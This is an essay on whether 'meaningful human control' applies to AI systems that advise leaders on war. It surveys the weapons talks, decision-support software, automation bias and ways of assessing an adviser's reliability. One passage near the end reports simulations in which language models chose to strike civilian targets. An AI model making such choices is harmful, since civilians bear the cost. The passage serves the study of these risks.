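# Meaningful Human Control over Strategic Decisions Prepared with AI Advice

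## What meaningful human control means and how AI came to advise on strategic decisions

Meaningful human control is a standard for the role people should play when machines are involved in the use of force. It requires that a person understand what the system does, have time to think, be able to intervene, and answer for the result. Campaigners proposed the standard for autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without further human action. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI outside weapons systems to sort intelligence, forecast what an adversary will do, and draft plans for people who then decide.

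An AI adviser could help prepare a strategic decision, meaning a state-level choice about starting, escalating, limiting or ending the use of force. A president or prime minister would still give the order, so there would be a "human in the loop", the usual term for an arrangement in which a person must approve an action before it happens. It is much harder to say whether that person would also have meaningful control, because being in the loop covers both a leader who has thought the matter through and one who has signed what the staff and the software prepared.

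### Where the four criteria come from

Article 36, a small British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do to civilians, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 objected that this could mean almost anything, and asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Later that year the group set out what "meaningful" required. The people behind an attack should have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects; a human should have to take a positive action to start the attack; and those who weighed the information and carried out the attack should be accountable for the results.

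Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed this idea in a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They started from two premises that they expected most states to share. The first is that a machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable. The second is that a human who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. From these they arrived at four elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability.

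The United States has never adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". A 2012 Department of Defense directive, revised in 2023, instead requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper, American diplomats argued that no fixed level of human involvement suits every weapon and setting, and that automation can sometimes carry out a commander's intention more accurately than manual control. They also distinguished control from judgement, since an operator who approves by reflex every strike the system recommends may control every function of the weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement. One objection to the American position is that a state that sets its own appropriate level can set it very low. But the Americans and the campaigners agree that reflexive approval is not enough, and this is the point that matters most when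 AI advises on decisions rather than firing weapons.

Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, who work on human factors for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, asked in *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems* (2019) what a person needs to be in control. Their conditions include freedom of choice, a means of affecting what the system does, time to decide, and enough understanding of the situation and the system to predict how it will behave. In a formal position published in May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on targets, duration, area and situation of use, together with human supervision and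 the ability to step in and switch the weapon off.

| Criterion | In plain terms | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person knows enough about the situation and the system to judge what the system produces. | Article 36; Roff and Moyes; Boardman and Butcher; the Red Cross position of 2021 |
| Time | The person has long enough to think before the decision takes effect. | Boardman and Butcher; implied by "timely" action in Roff and Moyes |
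| Ability to intervene | The person can refuse, change or stop what the system proposes or does. | Roff and Moyes; Boardman and Butcher; the Red Cross position of 2021 |
| Accountability | An identifiable person answers for the result. | Article 36; Roff and Moyes |

Of the four, time has the least basis in earlier work. Article 36's first list did not mention it separately, and Roff and Moyes were concerned with acting soon enough to stop a weapon, which is not quite the same as having enough time to reflect.

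### Where the weapons talks stand

No treaty contains any of this. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In 2023 the parties assigned a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without saying what kind. The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive drafts. By September 2026 more than 70 states regarded that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

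The drafts used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which Al-Monitor (2026) quoted in March and which borrows from both camps. They also covered the individual criteria. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, welcomed a passage on users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of meaningful human control. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the clause on human judgement and control, and another requiring the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

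The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026 without the second of those clauses or any of the four words. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared the report with the June draft and traced how this happened. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham answered the next day with definitions from AI and robotics, where the terms are in ordinary use. Traceability, for instance, means recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and actions. Türkiye objected that nobody can expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that it had not asked for that.

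States dropped other safeguards too, Hankyoreh 21 found. The June draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the information available before an attack, but does not require foreseeing a weapon's effects. The United States thought the clause redundant. Austria was baffled because the clause had long been in the text and no delegation had questioned it. States also dropped a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out on its own, and a rule against substantially changing a weapon's targets or mission parameters during operation without human approval.

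Even the word order was disputed. The June draft required "human judgement and control"; the alternative was "control and human judgement", which could allow control by something other than a human. Pakistan had defined both terms a year earlier. It said judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means the power to act on those judgements by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. The final report uses "control and human judgment". According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said it reads those words as setting no legal standard beyond existing law and as not requiring constant direct control.

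In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report understated the progress of the talks but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The decision on whether to open negotiations fell to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening them.

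Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the last night closely. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning, the text on the screen would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold is partisan, but an Associated Press report carried by ABC News also describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Nobody has settled what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding.

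Support for going further is broad. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Three weeks earlier, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, took as a sign of political support for international controls. Voting for a resolution commits a state to much less than a treaty does, so the lower figure is the better guide to support for a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has also adopted the campaigners' vocabulary. In the full title of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it calls on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Russia and the United States remain unpersuaded, and consensus requires their consent.

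### Advice is a different kind of system

A decision-support system is software that gives people information or recommendations while a human keeps the formal authority to decide. An autonomous weapon, once activated, may attack without further human action, but a decision-support system only produces a document, a map or a ranked list, and nothing more happens until a person acts.

The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that this definition is broader than it seems. Earlier drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated with a weapon. The adopted wording requires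 only that the parts operate together and be capable of the task, so an analytical engine that sometimes feeds data to a weapon might count as part of a weapon system, and states might then have to review it legally as they would a new weapon. This makes the status of targeting software less clear, but the definition still excludes a system that estimates for a cabinet how likely a neighbour is to invade, since such a system engages no target and a human stands between it and any use of force. The weapons talks have not addressed whether the standard should extend to such a system anyway.

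### A crisis decision, step by step

A hypothetical case shows where AI can enter a strategic decision. A government sees a neighbour's armoured brigades moving towards the border during what the neighbour calls an exercise.

Warning is the first step. A person or a machine has to notice that this year's exercise differs from last year's. Software can compare satellite images, intercepted communications and rail traffic with the normal pattern and flag differences. Machine learning is well suited to this because there is far more data than analysts can read, but it also determines which data they see.

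The next task is assessment, or working out what is going on. A language model can condense several hundred reports into two pages, but the reader sees only what the model selected. If the summary omits a report about the absence of field hospitals, for example, the reader does not learn of it.

Then the government needs to forecast how likely the neighbour is to attack within ten days, and what the neighbour would do if the government mobilised in response to its movements. AI can estimate the probability of an attack and simulate the neighbour's reaction many times. Both outputs are hard to check because invasions are rare and each has its own history.

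The next step is to draft options. Staff might traditionally bring a leader a short list: reinforce quietly, mobilise in public, strike first, or telephone the other capital. An AI adviser can draft twenty courses of action, with estimated costs and timings, while the staff are still assembling. A person or a program then cuts the twenty to a few.

To make a recommendation, the adviser ranks the remaining options. This requires weighing aims against each other, for example deciding how much risk of a wider war the government would accept to avoid losing a border province. A person may have set those weights, or they may be implicit in how a developer trained the model.

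The leader makes the choice and may also question the adviser directly. The leader then orders commanders to carry it out, and software can draft, check and transmit the instructions. Targeting systems are used from that point on.

The leader has formal authority over the choice, but every earlier stage shapes what the leader believes is happening and what seems possible. An error in the warning can affect all the stages that follow. If the software wrongly classifies the brigades' radio traffic as preparation for an attack, the assessment, the forecast and the options can all be competently prepared and still rest on a false premise.

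### From the battlefield to the war room

Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard have done the most to draw attention to these earlier steps. Debate about military AI is usually about the conduct of war under the laws of armed conflict, including which targets are attacked and with what harm to civilians. *Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) is instead about the decision to go to war, which falls under the United Nations Charter and its prohibition on the use of force. Erskine and Miller describe this as a shift from the battlefield to the war room.

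Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could enter the decision to go to war. The first is automated self-defence, where a machine carries out an act that amounts to starting a war. For instance, it might answer a cyberattack, or unmanned vessels from two navies might react to each other and escalate the encounter. The second is decision support, where AI advises and humans make the final decision. Governments have done more about the first danger than the second, at least for nuclear weapons, where several have pledged to keep a human in the loop. Erskine and Miller think it is understandable that AI advice has escaped regulation, because it is not visibly part of the chain of steps that ends in a killing, the same models have harmless civilian uses, the deliberations are secret, and states guard their freedom to decide on war.

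They call the more direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", but concede that this remains speculative. Their evidence is mostly indirect, drawn from the spread of AI through other fields, the pressure to match rivals, and the commercial interests of technology companies. They worry that leaders who take a system's output for reasoned judgement may defer to it and hand over responsibility without noticing. They support this by describing language models as mere predictors of the next symbol that cannot deliberate at all, which is less plausible now than when they wrote. The worry doesn't depend on that description, because leaders have more reason to defer to an adviser that reasons well and is usually right, and so get less practice in noticing when it is wrong.

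AI is already used to some extent in the early steps of the sequence. Erskine and Miller report that it contributes to intelligence collection and analysis, and so indirectly to decisions on war. The consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested systems that anticipate an adversary's attacks.

The evidence for the later steps comes mainly from companies' sales descriptions. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic joined the data firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Palantir promised to help officials "in their decision-making processes". In the same month Meta opened its Llama models to national security agencies. The contractor Scale AI built a version called Defense Llama and advertised it for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities.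 In December OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril, which spoke of faster and more accurate decisions under pressure. These announcements show that the tools are on offer, but not that a head of government has relied on one in choosing between war and peace.

The heaviest known use is in targeting. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme for recognising objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines imagery and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff pick out targets and match them with weapons. American forces used it in the 2026 war against Iran, and Israel has used AI to recommend targets in Gaza. These are decision-support systems, in which humans approve what the software proposes, and they offer evidence on how people behave when recommendations arrive quickly and in bulk. But they work below the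 level of strategic decisions, so Maven's role in finding targets in Iran doesn't show how the United States decided to go to war.

The two levels are connected. If software lets a staff prepare a strike in a day when it used to take weeks, a large opening attack becomes an option for a leader in a hurry.

### Trusting advice too much and too little

People who receive automated advice can err in two opposite directions. One is automation bias, which means following the advice even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Erskine and Miller use the term more loosely, for the general tendency to trust and follow computer outputs, but trusting a correct output is not an error. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that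 told them what to do. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were reliable. When the gauges contradicted the aid's instructions, they still followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

Algorithm aversion is the reverse, rejecting automated advice even when it is right. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast how well business school applicants would do, and let them stake their bonus on either a statistical model or human judgement. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecasts.

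In the simulator, the gauges showed who was right, and in the forecasting experiment, the students' later performance did. A leader in a crisis who reads that an attack is 70 per cent likely has no such check. If the government mobilises and no attack comes, nobody can be sure whether the advice was wrong or the mobilisation deterred it.

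## Whether a standard written for weapons can apply to advice

Suppose the government watching its neighbour's brigades has an AI adviser. The adviser assesses that an attack is likely, sets out four responses and recommends mobilisation, and the prime minister signs the order. The signature satisfies any rule that a human must make the decision, whether the prime minister spent a day questioning the assessment or a minute reading it. Such a rule excludes weapons that attack on their own, but it excludes no use of an AI adviser, because a human always makes the decision when the AI only advises.

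*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) shows how easily a design can meet a rule of this kind. It describes an AI assistant that reports objects moving into the security perimeter of a military camp. The human remains the "final and sole decision-maker", and users must click on each report to confirm that they have seen it. Users can click without judging the report, so the clicks record only that someone saw it. The design has better features, such as recommending that the user gather more information before deciding.

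Definitions of autonomous weapons don't cover systems that only give advice, but the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that the same type of software might either control a weapon or support a human decision about targets. The main difference may be whether the software's output goes to a weapon or to a person.

### The case for extending the standard

The argument for applying meaningful human control to advice has three steps:

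1. People must control the use of force because they have to catch failures, bear responsibility and exercise moral agency.
2. Advice can keep people from doing any of these things, even when a person signs the order.
3. So the criteria for control should apply to advice as well as to weapons.

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) identifies three roles for human control. As a "fail-safe actor", a person stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or doing excessive damage, as the laws of war require. As an "accountability attractor", a person is someone a court could hold criminally responsible for an unlawful attack. International criminal law punishes individuals and generally requires intent or knowledge, which everyone involved may lack if a machine chose the target. As a "moral agency enactor", a person ensures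 that a moral agent makes the decisions about life and death. This role is based on respect for human dignity, including that of enemy soldiers.

These grounds concern the conduct of war, so they need some adjustment to support control over a decision to start one. Catching failures needs the least adjustment. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, discuss a state that believes in good faith, but wrongly, that it is under attack and responds with force. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can justify the response, but if the false alarm concerned nuclear missiles, the result would be catastrophic either way. Responsibility also applies, since leaders answer politically, and in rare cases criminally, for starting wars. The argument from moral agency applies at least as well to a cabinet as to a soldier.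 The ICRC (2021) argued that removing human deliberation also removes the possibility that people will hold back from using force even when it would be lawful.

The dignity argument is the most disputed. Susanne Burri, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, contends that an armed robot killing an enemy combatant is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that checking whether a target is legitimate is different from valuing the life one may take. Someone who sides with Burri can still support extending the standard on the other two grounds.

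The fail-safe role depends on people catching errors that machines miss. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Current systems are far better, but the argument requires only that people and machines err in different cases. The argument would be weaker if an adviser became so accurate that most human corrections made its advice worse. Safety would then no longer be a reason for a government to have a responsible person decide, though other reasons would remain.

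Advice may defeat these roles even when a person stands between the advice and the act and could catch errors. Amoroso and colleagues argue that time pressure, too much information and incentives within the hierarchy often keep that person from checking or dissenting. They cite reporting by +972 Magazine on Israeli targeting in Gaza. One anonymous source said that staff were judged by how many targets they generated, and another that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for a system that erred in about 10 per cent of cases. If this reporting is accurate, an organisation can keep a human approver but remove most of the benefit of having one.

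Fear of blame can also discourage checking. As Amoroso and colleagues point out, an official who wrongly overrides the system takes the blame, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI. A leader who defers to the system instead of weighing the decision also exercises less moral agency.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists four properties that a system needs in order to preserve human authority:

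- Authorised staff can reject its output without disrupting their work.
- They can see which model, data and rules shaped the output.
- Ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review.
- The output cannot trigger action by itself.

Every AI adviser has the last property by definition. Someone has to build in the other three.

So a human signature is not enough to show control. The argument does not show that AI advice usually takes control away, which would require empirical evidence. It is also incomplete, because even if control serves the same purposes for advice as for weapons, criteria written for weapons may not achieve those purposes when applied to advice. For example, switching off a weapon can stop an attack, but a leader who switches off an AI adviser still believes what it reported.

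### What the requirement becomes

To address this gap, Amoroso and colleagues condense the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons into a single requirement, then derive a parallel one for decision-support systems. The wording of the weapons requirement is theirs; the ICRC itself published a list of recommended prohibitions and limits.

| | Requirement for weapons | Requirement for advice |
|---|---|---|
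| What people must be able to judge | Whether the weapon's design or the situation of use confines it to legitimate military targets | Whether the system's reading of the situation is true, whether its recommendations are sound, and what acting on them would probably lead to |
| What people must be able to do | Supervise, intervene in time and deactivate | Filter the system's information and advice |
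| Limits on use | Duration, scope and scale | None stated |

The main change when the standard is applied to advice is that the danger becomes a distorted picture of the world rather than misdirected force. This makes the requirement harder to meet. A commander can confine a weapon to a stretch of open sea for an hour without knowing how it classifies each ship, but a leader who receives an assessment has to judge whether it is true. That may be possible when the system reports brigades in a satellite image, because an analyst can look at the same image. A forecast that a neighbour will attack within ten days cannot yet be compared with any fact. Amoroso and colleagues' term "perceptual inferences" suits the sensors in their nuclear early-warning example better than it suits forecasts or lists of options. Their paper is mainly about operational decisions, and early warning is the part of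 it closest to a strategic decision.

Filtering is also weaker than deactivation because a leader who discards a recommendation after reading it cannot go back to thinking as if they had never seen it.

The advice version omits the limits on duration, scope and scale and does not replace them. This seems to me a mistake, because the weapons version relies heavily on those limits to reduce how much the user has to understand.

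A replacement might follow *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which recommends first deciding where, when and how AI may be used in a safety-critical decision, and only then adding a trained human in the loop. A government could, for example, let software flag unusual troop movements but not rank the options for responding to them.

### Tracking and tracing

A philosophical account of control offers another way to test a leader who relies on AI. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that for a person to be morally responsible for an action, whatever produces it must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone acting under a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven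 treat a machine as part of what produces the action, and turn the two tests into conditions called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. For the factual part they use the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which considers what would have happened if the facts had been different. Applied to a warning of attack, it requires two things:

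- If the neighbour were preparing to attack, the system would report an attack.
- If the neighbour were only holding an exercise, the system would not.

A system with a good record may still be responding to the wrong features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A warning system could have the same fault. Suppose that heavy rail traffic preceded every invasion in its training data, and that the neighbour has used rail transport for this year's exercise. The system would report an attack, and the prime minister could not tell from its past successes that it was relying on rail traffic.

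The system must also respond to the leader's reasons. If the prime minister would rather lose a border province than risk a wider war, the recommendation should reflect that and change if the prime minister's priorities do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work with probabilities, and leave open how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both conditions. The programmers know the system's limits but think responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. The same problem can arise when a prime minister uses AI advice.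 The prime minister knows who will answer for a war but may know little about the software, while the developers know the software but regard the decision as the government's.

A leader can do some of the checking before a crisis. Drunk drivers are responsible for the accidents they cause because they chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off whether the cockpit systems will allow the right response in an emergency. The pilot has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, and if they fail, responsibility may pass to them. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. On this account, a prime minister could have meaningful control over a decision made in an hour because of tests run and questions asked the year before.

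Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, thinks tracking demands too much. His example is a smart thermostat that keeps his office comfortable. When he wears a thick sweater, the thermostat lowers the temperature, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition that cold makes worse. The thermostat has failed to respond to a moral reason, but Wood says it is still under his control and he is at fault for forgetting the colleague.

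This is a fair objection for machines that carry out settings, but it has less force for advisers. An adviser changes what a leader believes and may change what the leader wants, whereas a thermostat does not change the temperature its owner wants. Wood himself draws a similar distinction between "will-extending" systems, which help people achieve what they have already decided, and "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over their judgement. He defends some weapons that operate without any human supervision as will-extending, because someone chose the target type, area and time beforehand. He regards decision-support systems as the typical will-offloading case, though he accepts that design and training can prevent it. If he is right, control over advice may be harder to keep than control over some autonomous weapons, although the human signature on a decision suggests the opposite.

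A decision can meet both conditions and still be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has control of it. By the same reasoning, a leader who wants a war and uses a well-understood AI adviser to plan it may have full meaningful control.

### Does the standard forbid too much or say too little?

Some critics think that requiring meaningful human control amounts to a ban. Wood argues that Article 36 and Human Rights Watch demand human control over each attack, which would in effect ban every weapon that works without human supervision. That would include anti-missile defences that have been used for decades and that few people object to.

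A strict reading would have a similar effect on advice. If leaders had to verify every inference behind an assessment, they could not use a language model that summarises several hundred reports, and they could hardly use a human intelligence agency either. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal could avoid this problem because it rejects a single level of control for all weapons. It sets a high level by default but lets states agree on exceptions for particular systems and uses, provided that people can still perform all three roles. For advice, this could mean light requirements for software that flags changes in rail traffic and heavy ones for software that recommends a first strike.

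A standard is also not wrong just because it would forbid something. If no leader could understand or challenge a system well enough to remain in control, keeping that system out of strategic decisions is the right result. The objection succeeds only against readings of the standard that would also rule out advice people can use responsibly.

Existing definitions of meaningful human control overlap a good deal, although others complain that "meaningful" has no agreed content. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that in 2021 international consensus stopped at the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. But *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports four elements that earlier reviews found in common: training and clear information for the operator, a means of intervening with enough time to use it, a predictable and well-tested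 system, and a framework for accountability. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) lists five: awareness, "weaponeering" (roughly, matching the weapon to the task), control of the context, predictability and accountability. The main unsettled question is how much of each is enough. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure control, but many legal standards, such as "reasonable care", share it and still rule out clear failures.

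*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records a more troubling criticism, which the lawyer Klaudia Klonowska made at a panel in The Hague. She said that the concept of meaningful human control has serious limitations outside weapons. In her account, it assumes that humans stand above the machine and can control it, that control is either present or absent, and that humans judge independently. In practice, she argued, nobody can separate the human's influence on a decision from the machine's. At the same panel, Neil Davison of the ICRC defended the focus on human control as an anchor for people's legal and ethical duties in war.

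Davison and Klonowska can both be right. People still bear the duties, as Davison says, and control can be a matter of degree. But Klonowska's point about separating influences counts against any measure that tries to divide a decision into human and machine shares.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would replace the standard with "meaningful human command". They understand control as direct supervision with the ability to intervene, and argue that this wastes the speed of autonomous machines and fails when an enemy jams communications. Their alternative builds on mission command, a doctrine of Prussian origin in which commanders state the purpose of an operation, its limits and the desired result, and leave the method to subordinates.

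They illustrate it with a story about a driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to favour concealment over speed and to report any deviation that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this afterwards.

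For machines that carry out orders, this fits military practice better than constant supervision, but it helps much less with advice. Under mission command, intent passes from the commander to the subordinate, whereas an AI adviser helps form that intent. In the story, for example, the vehicle offers three routes before leaving, with estimates of travel time and the risk of detection. The commander compares them, tries some adjustments and picks the second. The story describes no independent way for the commander to tell whether the estimates are right or whether the vehicle has missed a better route.

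The difficulty is greater for a state's leaders. A platoon commander works within a purpose that someone else has set, but a leader deciding on war must also decide the purpose, so there is no settled intent to hold the adviser to. Hepworth and colleagues also place accountability partly on the whole unit, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that an identifiable person answer for the result.

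### Two briefings for a president

Leaders have always acted on advice that they could not check. A president cannot personally interview an agency's informants or decrypt a message. Hepworth and colleagues observe that any information a person assesses can influence the decision, whether or not it comes from AI. If relying on unverified advice destroys control, then presidents never had control over their decisions, even before AI.

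A president might receive a single warning that a rival will attack within days, either from a human intelligence chief or from an AI adviser. If each has been right in nine of ten comparable cases and the president knows nothing else, the warning is equally likely to be correct from either source, and the president has equally good reason to believe it.

Advisers with equal records can still make different kinds of error. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue, about weapons, that a machine that matches human performance overall will not necessarily match it in each situation. Governments know from long experience that intelligence chiefs may defend an earlier judgement or tell presidents what they want to hear, and staff know to ask about both. They have had less time to learn where an AI adviser fails. If several agencies use the same model, a second opinion may repeat the first one's mistake. The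 AI's record may also be a weaker guide to its current performance, because the developer could have updated the model since the last of the ten cases.

Human and AI advisers differ less under questioning than one might expect. The president can ask either for reasons and for the evidence on the other side, and a current AI model will answer at length. Its answer may not describe what produced the assessment, but people also give mistaken accounts of their own reasoning in good faith.

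The clearest difference between the chief and an AI adviser is responsibility. The chief can lose the job, face an inquiry or resign in protest, and knows this when speaking. An AI adviser cannot answer for its advice in that way, so some person has to. A named official could examine the AI's assessment and present it as their own. That official could satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, provided that they understand the system and do more than read out its conclusions.

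Trust also develops differently. At the panel Woodcock recorded, Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, suggested that people treat an AI system like a new employee and give it more freedom as it does well. That works for tasks that recur often, but a president may face only one warning of this kind in a term. Hepworth and colleagues add that a commander can have confidence in a machine, but not the mutual trust that commanders and subordinates have in each other.

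These differences show that the president's control over human advice comes largely from the institutions around it, such as rival agencies, legislative oversight and staff who know the chief's habits. They do not show that the human chief is the better adviser. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) makes a similar point about armies, where standard command procedures give commanders acceptable but not absolute control. Governments can therefore hold AI advice to the four criteria without applying a double standard, so long as they ask for comparable safeguards and do not demand that the president personally verify everything.

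The choice between two briefers is also somewhat artificial. In its 2021 position, the ICRC rejected comparisons between humans and autonomous weapons, and instead compared people using one kind of weapon with people using another. The equivalent comparison here is between a president whose intelligence chief uses AI and one whose chief does not. A chief who has relied on an AI summary may not mention it, and the president may then trust the briefing as the work of a familiar person. To question it properly, the president would need to know which parts came from software and whether anyone had challenged them before the briefing.

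## Understanding: what a leader must know about the advice and the system

Once a leader knows which parts of a briefing came from software, the leader still has to judge whether to believe them. Three kinds of knowledge would help:

- how reliable the AI adviser is in situations like this one
- why it gave this assessment or recommendation
- what it left out

A leader can have all three of these without knowing how a neural network works, just as a minister can use a weather forecast without studying fluid dynamics. But a leader can also have any one of them without the other two.

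Suppose the adviser estimates a 70 per cent chance that the neighbour's brigades will attack within ten days. The prime minister may know that the adviser judged eleven of twelve earlier build-ups on this border correctly, which is some evidence of its reliability. The prime minister may still not know that the forecast depends on rail traffic, or that the summary omits a report that no field hospitals have moved.

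In another version of the story, the staff rerun the forecast without the rail reports, and the probability of an attack falls to 20 per cent. The prime minister now knows why the adviser predicted an attack. But if nobody has tested the adviser on this neighbour before, its reliability here is unknown, and the rerun does not reveal the field-hospital report.

Alternatively, an analyst who has read the whole file tells the prime minister about the missing report, but neither of them knows what produced the 70 per cent figure or how accurate the adviser's earlier forecasts were.

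Omissions are the hardest of the three to ask about, because a leader cannot question a report without knowing that it exists. The same is true of options, and Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap* that AI can determine which ones reach a commander.

### Why a good record is not enough

A leader cannot tell from an adviser's average accuracy how likely a particular warning is to be right. Suppose a system gives the correct verdict 95 per cent of the time, both when an attack is coming and when it is not, and 20 of every 1,000 comparable military build-ups end in an attack. The system will flag 19 of those 20, but also 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 19 of its 68 warnings, or 28 per cent, will be right. A prime minister who hears "95 per cent accurate" and then hears a warning could easily think war almost certain, when on these numbers it probably isn't coming. High accuracy does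 not even show that a system can detect attacks, since one that never warned of anything would be accurate 98 per cent of the time.

That calculation requires the rate at which such build-ups end in attack. Strategic crises are too rare to provide a good estimate of that rate or to measure the adviser's accuracy precisely. If the adviser has been right in nine of ten comparable cases, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 56 per cent to almost 100 per cent, and even that assumes the ten cases really were comparable.

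The neighbour may also be trying to deceive the system. If its generals suspect that the adviser watches the railways, they can move the brigades by road, or run empty trains to the border every autumn until the traffic looks normal. The adviser's record against neighbours who did not try to deceive it would then be a poor guide to its reliability. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* notes that adversarial, biased or incomplete data can distort AI-supported decisions in unpredictable ways.

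Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and can adjust. A government that mobilises may never find out.

Recommendations are even harder to score than forecasts because, as Drinkall (2025) points out in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, strategic decisions in a conflict rarely have a single right answer. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three models of the time and counted how often they chose to strike civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such choices per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Those models are now old, but the method is still useful because it lets a staff learn an adviser's tendencies even when nobody can mark its answers right or wrong.

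### What explanations do to judgement

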